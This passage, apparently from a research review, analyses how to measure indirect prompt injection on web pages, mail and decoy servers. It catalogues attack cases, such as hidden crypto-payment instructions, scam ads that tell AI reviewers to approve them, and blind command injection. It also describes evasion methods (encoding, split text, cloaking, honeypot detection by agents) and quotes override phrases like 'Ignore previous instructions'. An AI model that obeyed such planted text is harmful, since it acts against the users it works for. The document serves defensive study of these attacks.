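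The instance column adds up to 20,249, more than the 15,387 actual instances, because some instances have more than one label. Most disruption instances (8,469) ask for garbage, such as random strings or endless repetition. Disruption also includes 157 cases of command injection, in which the text tries to make the AI system run a destructive command, such as deleting files or database tables. Reputation manipulation covers promotion, demands for positive reviews and demands that the AI system cite a page as the authority on its subject. The 542 instances of citation demands come from only two hosts. Among the bot checks, 598 instances are traps that ask an AI system to contact an outside address or otherwise reveal itself, and some of these may be researchers' own tests.

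The host column shows that the labels don't clearly separate offence from defence. Disruption appears on 1,864 of the 2,042 hosts and data protection on 1,795, so at least 1,617 hosts must have both. Only 653 hosts have more than one instruction, so on at least 964 hosts the researchers judged a single instruction to be both an attack on the AI system and a defence of the site's content.

trackr.live objects that the paper does not break down the header instances by purpose, so nobody can say whether that half of the data is mostly harmless. The host counts give a partial answer. At most 416 hosts have an instruction outside the headers, so at least 1,379 of the 1,795 data-protection hosts must have one in a header. Most of the 1,648 hosts with header instructions are therefore trying to protect something, although many of them are also trying to disrupt the system that reads it. trackr.live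 adds a caution about authorship. The paper attributes most instances to site operators because the text appears in content they control, but an intruder, a plugin or an advertising script could have put it there.

Google sorted what it found into similar categories, while Unit 42 grades instructions by the harm they would do if an AI system followed them. The table lines up the nearest equivalents in the three schemes.

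| What the text asks for | Khodayari and colleagues | Google | Unit 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense or an odd tone of voice | Disruption | Harmless prank | Low severity |
| No scraping or training | Data protection | Deterring AI agents | Low severity |
| Refusal to process the page | Data protection | Deterring AI agents | Medium severity |
| Praise for a business or a page | Reputation manipulation | Search-engine optimisation | Medium, or high if it promotes a scam |
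| Secrets or hidden instructions | Data exfiltration | Malicious | Critical severity |
| Deletion of files or databases | Disruption (command injection) | Malicious | Critical severity |

Google also has a category called helpful guidance, for site owners' requests that AI summaries include useful context. The other two schemes have no clear counterpart. Google considers such text benign but notes that it would become malicious if it added misinformation or sent the reader to another site.

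Even the instructions at the bottom of the table are often less serious than they sound. Google's example of attempted data theft came from a website author who was running an experiment, and Google thought the file-deletion commands it found were unlikely to work. One of the 13 exfiltration attempts that Khodayari and colleagues found is an instruction for the AI system to email its prompt data along with a limerick about cheese. Unit 42 grades severity by potential damage, so an obvious joke could still be graded critical.

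### Whether a publisher's notice is an attack

On ericwbailey.website, Eric Bailey proposes ending every blog post with a hidden instruction to print the word "cabbage" an enormous number of times. He wants to make scraping his writing expensive for AI companies, and he hopes the request might even crash their models. He hides the text from both sight and screen readers so that people can use the page as before. Another site owner, writing on Go Make Things, put the same kind of instruction on every page after concluding that blocking bots individually was hopeless, because some do not identify themselves, others change their addresses, and new ones keep appearing.

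For these publishers, the issue is consent. Bailey and Andy Bell's *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well*, a version of the post with Bell's commentary, presents the instruction as a response to companies that take people's work without asking. Bell says his own site, which teaches web development, will probably start doing something similar. On this view, a text that says "do not train on this" is closer to a defence than an attack, because it sits on the publisher's own page and affects only machines that come to collect the content. Bell's remark also shows how a template can spread across many hosts without an organised campaign.

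Khodayari and colleagues nevertheless classify the cabbage instruction as system disruption, which they count as offensive. Unit 42 gives the same trick as an example of low severity, which it describes as playful, protective or non-malicious. Khodayari and colleagues look at what the text would do to a model, while Unit 42 also considers how much lasting damage would result.

Sewani is stricter. One of the ten injections in his post is a hidden notice claiming that the copyright owner forbids AI systems to answer questions about the page. He classes it as a denial-of-service attack because the ability to silence an AI system on demand could also defeat content moderation or product reviews. Another is a site owner's hidden request that summaries credit him by name and mention his consulting work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting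 AI Agents* (2026) covers the same ten examples and comments that several seem fairly innocuous.

The best argument for Sewani's position is that a planted instruction can affect scrapers and assistants alike. Bailey protected people who use screen readers, but someone who asks an AI assistant to summarise his page could still get a screenful of cabbages. The problem is more serious with bot checks, such as the line some employers add to job advertisements telling any AI system that writes an application to include a tell-tale phrase. The employer has a fair reason to want to know who wrote the application, but the line still fits the definition of indirect prompt injection exactly, because the assistant is working for the applicant and would expose them by obeying.

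A plain notice that forbids training is not meant to change what the AI system is doing, and few people would call it an attack. Such notices are rare in the collection, since 4,081 of the 4,093 data-protection instances are meant to replace the system's current task. About 61 per cent also use language intended to lift the model's restrictions, which the researchers call jailbreak framing, compared with 46 per cent of the disruptive instances. Most of the defensive texts therefore use the same methods as the offensive ones, and the remaining disagreement over whether to count them as attacks is about motive.

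Which side is right depends on what the count is for. The developer of an agent needs to know how much text could divert the agent from the user's task, so Bailey's cabbages belong in that total. An analyst who wants to know whether criminals have taken up prompt injection should leave them out, because instructions hidden by annoyed bloggers aren't evidence of criminal use. Khodayari and colleagues blame neither publishers nor AI companies, and argue for better machine-readable ways to state how content may be used. If publishers adopted such a system and removed their hidden instructions, the developer's count could fall sharply without any change in criminal use.

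### One collection, several totals

The purpose labels allow attempts in the same collection to be counted under different definitions. When a definition covers several labels, the count is a range, because the paper does not report how many instances or hosts have more than one label.

| Definition of an attempt | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Any instruction aimed at an AI system | 15,387 | 2,042 |
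| Any instruction with an offensive label | 8,894 to 10,428 | 1,864 to 2,013 |
| Reputation manipulation, destructive commands or theft of information | 1,521 to 1,691 | 139 to 173 |
| Destructive commands or theft of information | 157 to 170 | 24 to 34 |
| Theft of information only | 13 | 10 |

A news story could accurately report that researchers had found prompt injections on more than 2,000 hosts. If the reporter used the breakdown by purpose instead of the total, the story could accurately report attempts at destruction or theft on about 30.

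The narrow definition also lowers the prevalence. Khodayari and colleagues do not report purposes separately for Common Crawl, but even if all 34 hosts came from there, they would amount to 1.4 per million, compared with 11.5 per million for all planted instructions.

The smaller totals could overcount hostile attempts, because some of the destructive commands are probably jokes, or undercount them, because the 2,632 instances with no clear purpose could include hostile ones. Adding all of those instances to the destruction and theft group, which the researchers identified as the most dangerous, would raise its maximum from 170 instances to 2,802 and from 34 hosts to 155.

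Khodayari and colleagues have published the text of the instructions and plan to include the labels in their public package, so other researchers can apply their own definitions. They removed the web addresses to avoid exposing the sites, and they offer the full data only to researchers who apply for it. Users of the public version can reclassify an instruction by its wording but cannot visit the page to see what surrounds it.

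## Estimating how much a scan misses

Reviewers can remove false matches from a scan's results, but they never see the instructions the search missed. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound for this reason, and they don't say how far the true count exceeds it. Several standard methods can estimate part of the gap, and the right one depends on why the scan missed the text.

### How instructions escape

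A scan counts a planted instruction only if the archive holds it as readable text and the search recognises its wording. A search for fixed phrases can miss instructions that are worded differently. Zscaler, a security company, found a website posing as documentation for a Python library. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, hidden text on the page gave AI agents step-by-step instructions for paying a "license fee" in cryptocurrency. Such text can work without cancelling the agent's earlier instructions, because it presents the payment as part of the agent's existing task. A search for override phrases could easily miss it.

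Zscaler ran its own agent on the site with 26 models, and four of them made the payment. The attacker's wallet had received some money, but not in the amount specified on the page, so those payments do not show that an agent in real use obeyed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a second site that imitated the cryptocurrency service DeBank, with hidden text telling agents to treat it as the authoritative version and rank it first. Two models accepted the imitation when they had no reference for the real site. These tests differ too much from the summarising test, in which models followed the planted instruction in 1.6 per cent of runs, to compare the rates. They do raise the possibility that the text a phrase list misses steers agents better than the text it finds.

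Some manipulation contains no instruction. *ResumeShield* repeats a finding from the large résumé study that hidden false qualifications can work more reliably than hidden instructions, because many screening systems sort a résumé's contents into fields before scoring it. False qualifications are not prompt injections, so a scan can correctly skip them, but the resulting count leaves out a method that cheating applicants may prefer.

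A list of English phrases can also miss instructions written in other languages. If half of all planted instructions were in other languages, the list would find at most about half of the total, however many phrases it contained.

An author can also encode an instruction, alter some of its letters, or split it across several parts of the page. An AI system may still reconstruct the instruction, but a program that searches the page's text for the original phrase will miss it. The program will also miss text inside a picture, which an agent that works from screenshots may be able to read.

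Other pages run a script to build part of their text after they open in a browser. An archive of server responses contains the script but not the finished text. A search can still find the instruction if the script contains it in plain words, but the script may be in a different file. In one case Unit 42 describes, the page loaded the instruction to buy a subscription from a separate script file.

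Opening every page in a browser would recover much of this text, but it would be slow. Khodayari and colleagues gave each page 30 seconds to load in their visibility test. At that pace, 50 browsers running in parallel would need about 23 years to load 1.2 billion pages.

Finally, the archive may not hold the text at all. It leaves out pages behind logins, and a web scan does not reach emails or most private documents. Planted text can also appear in unexpected places. *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) mentions white-on-white text in a US court filing.

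### One advertisement, 24 attempts

In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a web page that combines most of these techniques. The page advertises "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its hidden text tells AI systems that review advertisements to approve the page, which they would otherwise reject as a scam. Unit 42 counted 24 injection attempts on the page, and the page's author had labelled the techniques in the code. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such text fooling an ad-checking system in real use.

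Hiding text from people and hiding it from a scan are different things, and the page does both.

| Technique on the page | Effect on a phrase search of the stored page |
|---|---|
| Text made invisible by its size, colour or position | None, because the words are still in the file |
| Text inside the code of an image, or in an element's attributes | Lost if the search reads only extracted text |
| Encoded text | The characters no longer match the phrase |
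| Altered letters or a split sentence | The phrase is no longer intact |
| The same command in several languages | An English list matches only the English version |
| Text that a script assembles after a delay | The finished text is not in the file |
| Text drawn as a picture | There are no characters to match |

According to Unit 42, the author repeated the command so that at least one version might get past a security tool. The repetition also helps a researcher who counts pages, since one match is enough to find the page. If a scan had an independent 10 per cent chance of catching each attempt, it would catch at least one of the 24 in 92 per cent of cases. In real scans the chances are not independent, because a phrase list that lacks the right phrase will miss every plain-text copy of it. A scan that caught only one attempt on this page would have a recall of 4 per cent for instances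 and 100 per cent for pages, so a recall figure means little unless it states which of the two it measures.

A scan usually has only one chance to catch an affected page, since 75.8 per cent of the pages in Unit 42's data contain a single injected prompt. Elaborate disguises appear to be rare among the prompts Unit 42 found. It classes 85.2 per cent of the persuasion methods as social engineering, such as a false claim of authority, 2.1 per cent as instructions in several languages and 1.8 per cent as split text. But Unit 42 could only count what its own detectors caught, so a disguise that usually defeats the detectors would have a small share even if attackers used it often.

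### Cloaking

Search engines have dealt for years with cloaking, in which a site shows crawlers one page and people another. *Cloaker Catcher* (2017), a paper on detecting cloaking, lists the signs sites use to tell visitors apart, including the name a browser or crawler declares (its user-agent string), its network address, the link it arrived from, cookies from earlier visits, and whether it runs scripts. Sites often combine several of these.

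A site could use the same signs to serve an instruction only to AI agents. *A Whole New World* (2025) applies the idea to agents that browse the web, and the security company SPLX ran controlled experiments in which a site recognised AI crawlers and gave them altered content. These experiments show that the method works, but not that attackers use it. Google, Unit 42, and Khodayari and colleagues don't describe any live site caught serving an injection only to AI agents. That is weak evidence that no site does this, especially from the two teams that searched Common Crawl, because a cloaking site could have given Common Crawl's crawler the harmless version.

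Some sites already sort their visitors in this way. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, searched the headers of 217 million responses from Common Crawl's September 2026 snapshot for text aimed at AI systems. She found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the site had classed the visitor as an AI bot. The visitor was always Common Crawl's crawler, and 136 of the sites had classed it as one. A site that served instructions to every visitor it classed as an AI bot would therefore probably serve them to Common Crawl, and the archive would include them. The archive would not include instructions that a site served only to particular agents or withheld from known crawlers.

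Researchers detect cloaking by requesting the same page under different identities and comparing the results, an approach that *The Chameleon Attack* (2020) describes in its review of earlier work. This works less well for AI agents, because a researcher can copy an agent's declared name but not the network address of the company that runs it. Many differences are also harmless. For example, Cloudflare's Markdown for Agents offers agents a page's content in a simpler format, as Search Engine Journal's *Why We Should Fear The Shadow Web We're Building For AI* describes. Researchers would therefore have to look for instructions that appear only in the agent's version.

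### What the list puts into the results

Khodayari and colleagues found that 99 per cent of instances are task overrides, but this result is partly circular because many of their indicators describe overrides. The ten templates that appear on the most pages all contain a command to ignore or disregard earlier instructions. The researchers acknowledge that their findings describe their collection and do not rule out subtler methods elsewhere on the web.

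Other studies have the same problem. Google started with signatures such as "if you are an AI" and found little sophistication, as one would expect from a search for well-known phrases. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Forcepoint, where Sewani works, flagged pages by patterns such as "Ignore previous instructions" and "If you are an LLM". Infosecurity Magazine's account of the same research lists these phrases among the "common triggers" that Forcepoint uncovered, which presents the search terms as a finding. The three studies can't confirm one another on this point, because they looked for overlapping phrases.

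The list of search patterns does not fully explain why overrides dominated. Khodayari and colleagues also searched for commands to change role and to reveal confidential context, yet they found only 13 attempts to extract secrets or hidden instructions.

Andrews offers a more independent check, because she started with any header written for an AI system. She found 7,959 sites with such headers, most of which pointed agents to another resource, such as a file describing the site. Only 30 sites sent injection attempts, and she describes their text as plain commands to ignore earlier instructions. Crude overrides therefore seem typical of injections in headers, whichever way one searches. They may be less typical in page text, where an author who wants to hide an instruction from people has more reason to disguise it.

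Researchers can make the estimate less circular by searching first for a feature other than wording. Zhang and colleagues did this with résumés, looking for hidden text and then judging its content.

### Seeding the scan with known examples

To measure recall directly, researchers can insert known injections into ordinary stored pages and run the entire scan on them.

recall = seeds found ÷ seeds inserted

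If the scan finds 120 of 200 seeds, its recall is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 53 to 67 per cent. The reviewers should not know which matches are seeds, so that the test also measures how often they discard a real instruction by mistake.

The interval is valid only if the seeds are a random sample of real injections, and they never are, because researchers can insert only examples that are already known. Most indicators also come from published examples, so a scan seeded with those would mostly test the indicators on the examples they came from and give a recall near 100 per cent.

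A fairer test would use examples from people who had no part in the list. These could come from Unit 42's report, which describes twelve cases in detail and which Khodayari and colleagues do not name among the sources of their indicators. If the list matched nine of the twelve, the estimated recall would be 75 per cent, with a confidence interval of 43 to 95 per cent. Even this test would be too easy, because Unit 42's own systems detected all twelve cases.

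Seeding works better for comparing types of injection. Overall recall is an average over the types, weighted by how common each one is:

recall = (share of type A × recall on A) + (share of type B × recall on B) + …

Suppose a scan finds 90 per cent of seeded plain English overrides and 10 per cent of all other seeded injections. Its overall recall in the wild then depends on what share of real injections are plain English overrides, which nobody has measured.

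| Plain English overrides, as a share of all real injections | Overall recall |
|---|---|
| 95% | 86% |
| 60% | 58% |
| 30% | 34% |

The scan's own results can't show the share, because the scan finds plain overrides most easily. In this example, the scan would return almost nothing but overrides in the first row, and four out of five instances it returned would still be overrides in the third.

Seeds planted in stored pages also test only the matching and review steps. To test the crawler, researchers would have to publish seeds on live sites and check whether they appear in a later snapshot.

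### Labelling pages that the scan did not flag

Researchers can also read a random sample of the unflagged pages and scale up whatever they find:

missed pages = unflagged pages × (injections found ÷ pages read)

This method does not depend on known examples, but planted instructions are so rare that a sample of ordinary size will contain none. By the rule of three, if a random sample of n pages contains no injections, the true rate is below 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. The 3 comes from the chance of an empty sample, which is about e^(−n × rate) and falls to 5 per cent when n × rate is about 3.

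To rule out a rate of 10 per million, researchers would therefore need about 300,000 clean pages. At 30 seconds per page, checking them would take one person 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Even then, the scan could have missed up to 12,000 pages among the 1.2 billion, more than the 9,676 that Khodayari and colleagues found, so recall could be as low as 45 per cent. Showing that recall was at least 90 per cent would require about 3.3 million clean pages.

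An automated detector could do the first reading, and people would then check only what it flagged. Zhang and colleagues' detector cost a hundredth of a cent per résumé when they ran it on their full collection. At that price, 300,000 documents would cost about $30, though web pages are longer and that detector looks only for hidden text. The sample would measure how much the detector finds that the phrase search misses, but any instruction missed by both would remain uncounted.

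Stratified sampling makes better use of the reading effort. Researchers divide the unflagged pages into groups and read far more pages from the groups where injections are likely. They scale up the count from each group separately and add the results.

Suppose that 1.2 million of the 1.2 billion pages contain hidden text that mentions AI but matches no indicator. Researchers read 3,000 of these pages and find 15 injections, a rate of 0.5 per cent. The group would then contain about 6,000 pages with injections that the scan missed, with a confidence interval of roughly 3,400 to 9,900. A simple random sample of 3,000 pages from the entire archive would include, on average, 0.015 of those 6,000 pages, so it would almost certainly miss them all.

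Together with the 9,676 known pages, the estimate implies a recall of at most about 62 per cent, since the other 1.2 billion pages may contain more injections. Reading 3,000 of those pages and finding no injections would rule out only rates above one in a thousand, or 1.2 million pages. Stratified sampling is therefore good at finding misses where researchers expect them but does little to rule them out elsewhere.

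Andrews's results suggest that suitable groups exist. Her search for AI-related keywords in headers reduced 217 million responses to about 9,700 sites, including 1,709 whose headers did not address AI systems. About one site in 320 had an injection attempt. One person could read a response from each of the 9,700 sites in about two weeks. But the keywords that define a group must be broader than the original indicators, or the sample will have the same gaps as the scan.

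### Capture-recapture on hosts

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and later making a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably contained about a tenth of all the fish. Researchers with two independent lists of hosts can use the same reasoning:

total = (hosts on list 1 × hosts on list 2) ÷ hosts on both lists

Khodayari and colleagues found 285 hosts through Common Crawl, 1,700 through Censys and 155 through Shodan. These add up to 2,140 listings, but the combined collection has only 2,042 distinct hosts, so 98 listings are repeats. Some of these may be hosts that Censys and Shodan share, so at most 98 hosts appear in both Common Crawl and one of the other two. Censys and Shodan have 1,855 listings between them, so with an overlap of 98 the formula gives 285 × 1,855 ÷ 98, or about 5,400 hosts.

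A smaller overlap would raise the estimate. If half of the repeats were shared only by Censys and Shodan, the formula would give about 10,500 hosts. On the lowest estimate, the combined search found at most 38 per cent of the hosts, and Common Crawl alone found about 5 per cent. Templates show a similar pattern. The sources contributed 283, 99 and 18 templates, of which 363 are distinct, so the formula gives at least about 900. The formula can't be used for pages, because the three page counts add up exactly to the combined total, which means there is no overlap to divide by.

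These results are lower limits on what the formula returns, not on the true number of hosts. The formula assumes that being on one list makes a host no more or less likely to be on the other, and that every host had some chance of appearing on each list. Neither assumption holds for these sources.

A large and well-connected site is more likely to appear on both lists, which makes the overlap too big and the estimate too low. But Censys and Shodan also find servers that nobody links to, which Common Crawl has little chance of reaching, and this makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high. At least 733 hosts with the template that asks for endless repetition came only from Censys or Shodan. If Common Crawl could never have reached them, they should be left out of the formula and added back afterwards, which lowers the estimate from 5,400 to about 4,000. The only firm minimum is the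 2,042 hosts that the researchers found.

An even bigger limitation is that all three searches used the same indicators. A host whose instructions contain none of the listed phrases could not appear in any of the results, so the formula cannot account for it. The 5,400 estimates only the number of hosts with listed wordings, correcting for gaps in which servers the sources cover. To estimate gaps in wording, researchers could search the same pages in two ways, for example by phrase and by hidden text. If the phrase search found 100 hosts, the hidden-text search found 80, and 40 appeared in both, the estimated total would be about 200. Independence would be doubtful here too, since an author who hides text may also choose particular words.

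### Correcting the rate

Once researchers have an estimate of recall, they can correct the prevalence. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the usual formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and flag some healthy people:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

The share of pages a scan flags is the true rate times recall (real injections caught) plus the share of harmless pages times the false-positive rate (false alarms). Solving for the true rate gives the formula.

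For rare events, the correction is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. In Common Crawl, 17.0 pages per million matched an indicator, and review showed that 8.9 per million were false matches, which leaves about 8 per million. Without the review, the researchers would have had to guess the false-positive rate. A guess of 15 per million would have left only 2 per million to divide by recall, and a guess of 20 would have made the estimated prevalence negative.

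Manual review removes this problem. If the reviewers discard every false match, the false-positive rate is zero and the formula reduces to:

true rate = validated rate ÷ recall

This is the same correction that uses precision and recall to relate flagged items to real injections. For the 8 pages per million in Common Crawl, it gives the following results.

| Assumed recall | Pages per million | Pages among the 1.2 billion scanned |
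|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 9,700 |
| 50% | 16 | 19,400 |
| 10% | 80 | 97,000 |

Even at a recall of 10 per cent, only one page in 12,500 would contain a planted instruction. Lowering the assumed recall from 50 to 10 per cent raises the estimate fivefold, which is far more than the chance error in the number of hosts. No published test of the full scan shows which row is closest to the truth. A seeding test that found a recall of 53 to 67 per cent would narrow the estimate to 12 to 15 pages per million, but only for the types of injection that the seeds represent.

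Changes in recall can also create false trends. Google's 32 per cent rise in malicious finds would appear without any real increase if recall had risen from 50 to 66 per cent, perhaps because more attackers had copied a popular phrase. If attackers moved away from the well-known phrases, the count could fall while the real number grew. Researchers who report a trend should test the same scan on fresh examples from each period.

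### What none of the methods can reach

Each method measures some causes of missed instructions and is blind to others.

| Cause of the miss | Seeding | Labelled sample | Capture-recapture with a shared list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted wording | Only wordings the researchers thought of | Yes | No |
| Other languages | If the seeds include them | If the reviewers can read them | No |
| Encoded or split text | If the seeds include it | If the reviewers decode the page | No |
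| Images and scripts | If the seeds include them | If the reviewers open the page in a browser | No |
| Unlinked servers | No | No | Partly |
| Pages behind logins | No | No | No |
| Cloaking | No | No | No |

An archive scan has zero recall for pages behind logins and cloaked pages, so correcting for recall would mean dividing by zero. Seeding or sampling in the archive cannot help, because the archive never contained the text. A corrected rate applies only to instructions that the archive could have held, and the definition of the denominator should include that limit.

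Researchers can measure cloaking separately by requesting the same pages as a person's browser and as an AI agent. If 5,000 random hosts showed no difference in instructions, then by the rule of three, cloaked injections could still affect up to 600 hosts per million, about 50 times the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found for all planted instructions. Researchers would need about 260,000 hosts with no difference to rule out a rate equal to theirs. A program could make that many requests, but only the company behind an agent can make them from the agent's real network addresses.

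For social networks, customer-support systems and private mailboxes, an outside researcher has no list of pages to sample from. The platforms that hold the content and the companies whose agents read it could count the injections there.

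## Honeypots and canary documents

Archive scans cannot show injection attempts or obedience, so researchers set traps to record them. They use the word "honeypot" for two different designs. Decoy agents and AI services record attempts, while canary documents detect readers that obey the instructions in them, whether or not anyone is attacking. Khodayari and colleagues add to the confusion by using "honeypots" for canary-like instructions they found on the web, whereas security companies use the word for decoy servers.

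### Decoys that wait for attackers

Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, set up decoy AI services across several cloud providers and regions. The decoys included agents, model servers, and gateways that pass requests to AI providers. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* explains that this spread helps separate internet-wide scanning from attacks on a particular target. The team also had to balance the risk that attackers would turn a permissive decoy against other people's systems with the risk that a rigid, obviously fake one would teach researchers almost nothing.

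Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts. Almost 3,000 of them came from a little over 20 addresses and tried to make LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, reveal its stored keys. Nearly 600 more came from eight addresses and exploited another flaw in the same program. Other intruders used the decoys as free computing power, and one ran an autonomous hacking agent through a decoy against a French shopping site. Zenity doesn't count prompt injections separately or give the length of the whole observation period, so readers can't calculate a rate of prompt injection from the total.

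*Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, published in August 2026 by the cloud security company Wiz, describes attacks on decoys that Wiz ran of LiteLLM, Flowise, LangChain, Ollama and other AI software. One of the three attack patterns it describes is "blind" prompt injection, in which the attacker asks an agent to run a command that contacts an address the attacker controls. The attacker learns from the contact that the agent obeyed, even without seeing its reply. Successful sessions ended with the attacker installing a cryptocurrency miner.

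Wiz identified these attacks from the commands that ran on its decoys and the lookups those commands triggered. It did not capture the prompts, and the example it prints is a reconstruction. Some doubt remains because an attacker who exploited an ordinary software flaw could run the same commands without involving the model, and Wiz does not explain how it ruled that out. The report is good evidence that attackers probably use this method, but it gives no number of events, so it can't be used to estimate how often.

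*InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes a single server that imitates 14 AI services but runs no model and executes nothing it receives. It sends prepared replies and stores the requests. Such a decoy can record an attacker's prompt word for word but cannot show whether the prompt would have worked. A decoy that recorded both the prompt and the resulting commands would remove most of the doubt about Wiz's cases.

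| | Zenity | Wiz | Hammouchi and Lenzini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys | Many, across clouds and regions | Several kinds of AI software | One server, 14 imitated services |
| Duration | Not stated | 90 days | Eight weeks, May to July 2026 |
| Events | Nearly 10,000 attack attempts | No total | 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses |
| Prompt injections | Not counted separately | Inferred from effects, not counted | Not counted separately |

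The events in the table are not comparable, because Hammouchi and Lenzini count every request, including harmless scans, while Zenity counts what it considers attacks. The choice of unit matters here as much as it does for web pages. In the Luxembourg data, 601 requests carried a program for stealing credentials, but they came from three addresses and contained two versions of the same program. They could be counted as 601 attacks, three attackers or one tool.

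An attacker who sends a prompt straight to an exposed agent is using direct injection. To record indirect injection attempts, a decoy agent would have to read outside content during a task, for example by managing a mailbox that strangers can email. None of the three projects reports results from such a decoy.

### Who visits a decoy

On the Luxembourg server, 71 per cent of source addresses sent one request and never returned, and 64 per cent of all requests were only for the list of models or the front page. Many of the addresses belonged to known scanning services. A decoy therefore gives a good picture of the background traffic that reaches any exposed machine. It is much less likely to attract an attacker who has chosen a particular company, because it has no customers, staff or business worth attacking.

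Skilled attackers may also recognise a decoy. Hammouchi and Lenzini list several signs that could give theirs away. Their decoy cannot answer questions that require reasoning, eventually repeats its replies, and responds in milliseconds where a real model would take seconds. An attacker who waits for a command to take effect will also notice that nothing happens.

AI agents can learn to look for signs of a honeypot. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a hacking agent identified 97 per cent of open-source honeypots when its prompt listed clues to look for, compared with 19 per cent without them. The paper also cites a project that lets agents skip any machine they suspect is a honeypot. If attackers adopt these methods, honeypots could record fewer attacks while real attacks increase.

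Because of the two biases, a decoy count can't be scaled up to the whole internet. Doubling the number of decoys would roughly double the scans recorded, but it might add no targeted attacks. Hammouchi and Lenzini also planted fake credentials and markers that would reveal whether an AI system had processed stolen data. Neither produced a signal in eight weeks. They call this result "primarily a statement about the deployment, not about the world", since nobody can use a planted credential before finding it.

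### A decoy that tests its visitors

Palisade Research combined the two designs. Its decoy servers attract hackers and contain instructions that test whether the visitor is an AI agent. The researchers are themselves performing indirect prompt injection, because they plant text that an agent reads while working for a hacker.

For *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) modified Cowrie, a standard decoy that imitates SSH, the usual way of logging in to a server remotely. They placed it on ten internet addresses in various countries, gave it sensitive-sounding domain names and had Shodan and Censys list it. They planted the instructions in login messages, the output of common commands and some files.

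A visitor is classed as a "potential" AI agent if it follows a planted instruction. Some instructions require an answer that is not in the text, such as the name of the first US president, so a scripted bot cannot pass by copying. A potential agent is classed as "confirmed" if it also responds quickly. The researchers' own GPT-4o test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while a person needs several seconds to read and type.

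Neither a fast response nor obedience to a planted instruction is enough on its own to identify an LLM agent. Most ordinary bots also respond in under 1.7 seconds, so a fast response can only rule out people. A person can follow a planted instruction, so obedience mainly rules out ordinary bots. In one early session, the visitor obeyed but often took more than 10 seconds between commands, and the researchers suspect it was a person.

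The speed test can also reject real agents. An agent whose model reasons at length before each command would take longer than the GPT-4o agents and stay in the "potential" group. Reworr says in an online post about the project that the team still plans to measure the method's precision and recall. The table shows the counts at three dates.

| Source | Interactions | Potential agents | Confirmed agents |
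|---|---|---|---|
| Reworr's post, after three months | 7,584,034 | 7 | 1 |
| Reworr and Volkov, January 2025 | 8,130,731 | 8 | Not stated |
| Palisade Research's dashboard, December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 3 |

The last row comes from Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, a public page that shows running totals. Fewer than one interaction in a million involved a potential agent, but this is not the share of attackers that are agents, because a bot that guesses passwords all day adds thousands of interactions and an agent that breaks in at its first attempt adds only one. The busiest address made 156,368 attempts, about 11,000 times as many as all the potential agents together. The share of distinct visitors that are potential agents would be a better measure.

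### What three events can show

With only three confirmed agents, chance alone creates a lot of uncertainty. If events happen independently at a steady average rate, the number seen in a fixed period follows a Poisson distribution. When the average is λ, the probability of seeing exactly k events is:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

The usual 95 per cent interval contains every average that is reasonably compatible with the count. It runs from the average at which three or more events would have a 2.5 per cent chance to the average at which three or fewer would have a 2.5 per cent chance.

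Lower end: 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 0.6

Upper end: e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 8.8

Three observed events are therefore compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 per period of the same length. With 16.6 million interactions in the period, that is a rate of between one confirmed agent per 27 million interactions and one per 1.9 million.

| Events observed | 95 per cent interval for the average |
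|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 7 | 2.8 to 14.4 |
| 14 | 7.7 to 23.5 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |

The decoys recorded three confirmed agents in a little over a year. At that pace, it would take nearly 40 years to record 100, enough for a reasonably narrow confidence interval. The rise from one confirmed agent to three isn't evidence of growth either, because the number of interactions more than doubled over the same period.

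The row for 14 events should not be used for the 14 potential agents, because those events were not independent. They came from only seven addresses, two of which made four attempts each and one of which made two. Two of these three addresses are almost identical, so they may belong to one operator. Counting addresses gives seven, with an interval of 2.8 to 14.4. The three confirmed agents came from three different addresses, so the Poisson calculation is more reasonable for them.

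Whether potential agents became rarer depends on whether they are counted per interaction or per month. The first 8.1 million interactions included eight and the next 8.5 million included six, a difference that could easily be chance. But the first eight appeared in about three months and the next six took almost eleven, so the monthly rate fell from about 2.7 to about 0.6. The server was also receiving far fewer interactions per month. Hackers may have used fewer agents, or their agents may have become better at ignoring planted instructions. The count cannot show which, and the Poisson interval does not account for either possibility.

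### A canary on a personal website

In April 2026, Monperrus placed canaries on pages of his own website for *Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026). Each visit returned one of three hidden instructions, chosen at random. All three directed the reading system to request a particular address and include its own name and a code identifying the instruction. He counted a request as full confirmation only if it contained both.

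The server logged 59 requests in 11 days. After Monperrus removed 11 of his own tests, 48 remained, and none was a full confirmation. One of his tables lists 11 partial confirmations, which included the code but no real name, and another lists 10. His summary categories add up to 48 only if there were 10, but his breakdown by instruction adds up to 11. The disputed request changes the number of partial confirmations by about a tenth.

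Monperrus interprets the partial confirmations as AI crawlers carrying out the instruction. In the breakdown, four came from GPTBot, OpenAI's web crawler, and three from Baiduspider, the crawler of the Chinese search company Baidu. By subtraction, the other four came from a visitor identifying itself as the Firefox browser, which could have been a person who had looked at the page's source code.

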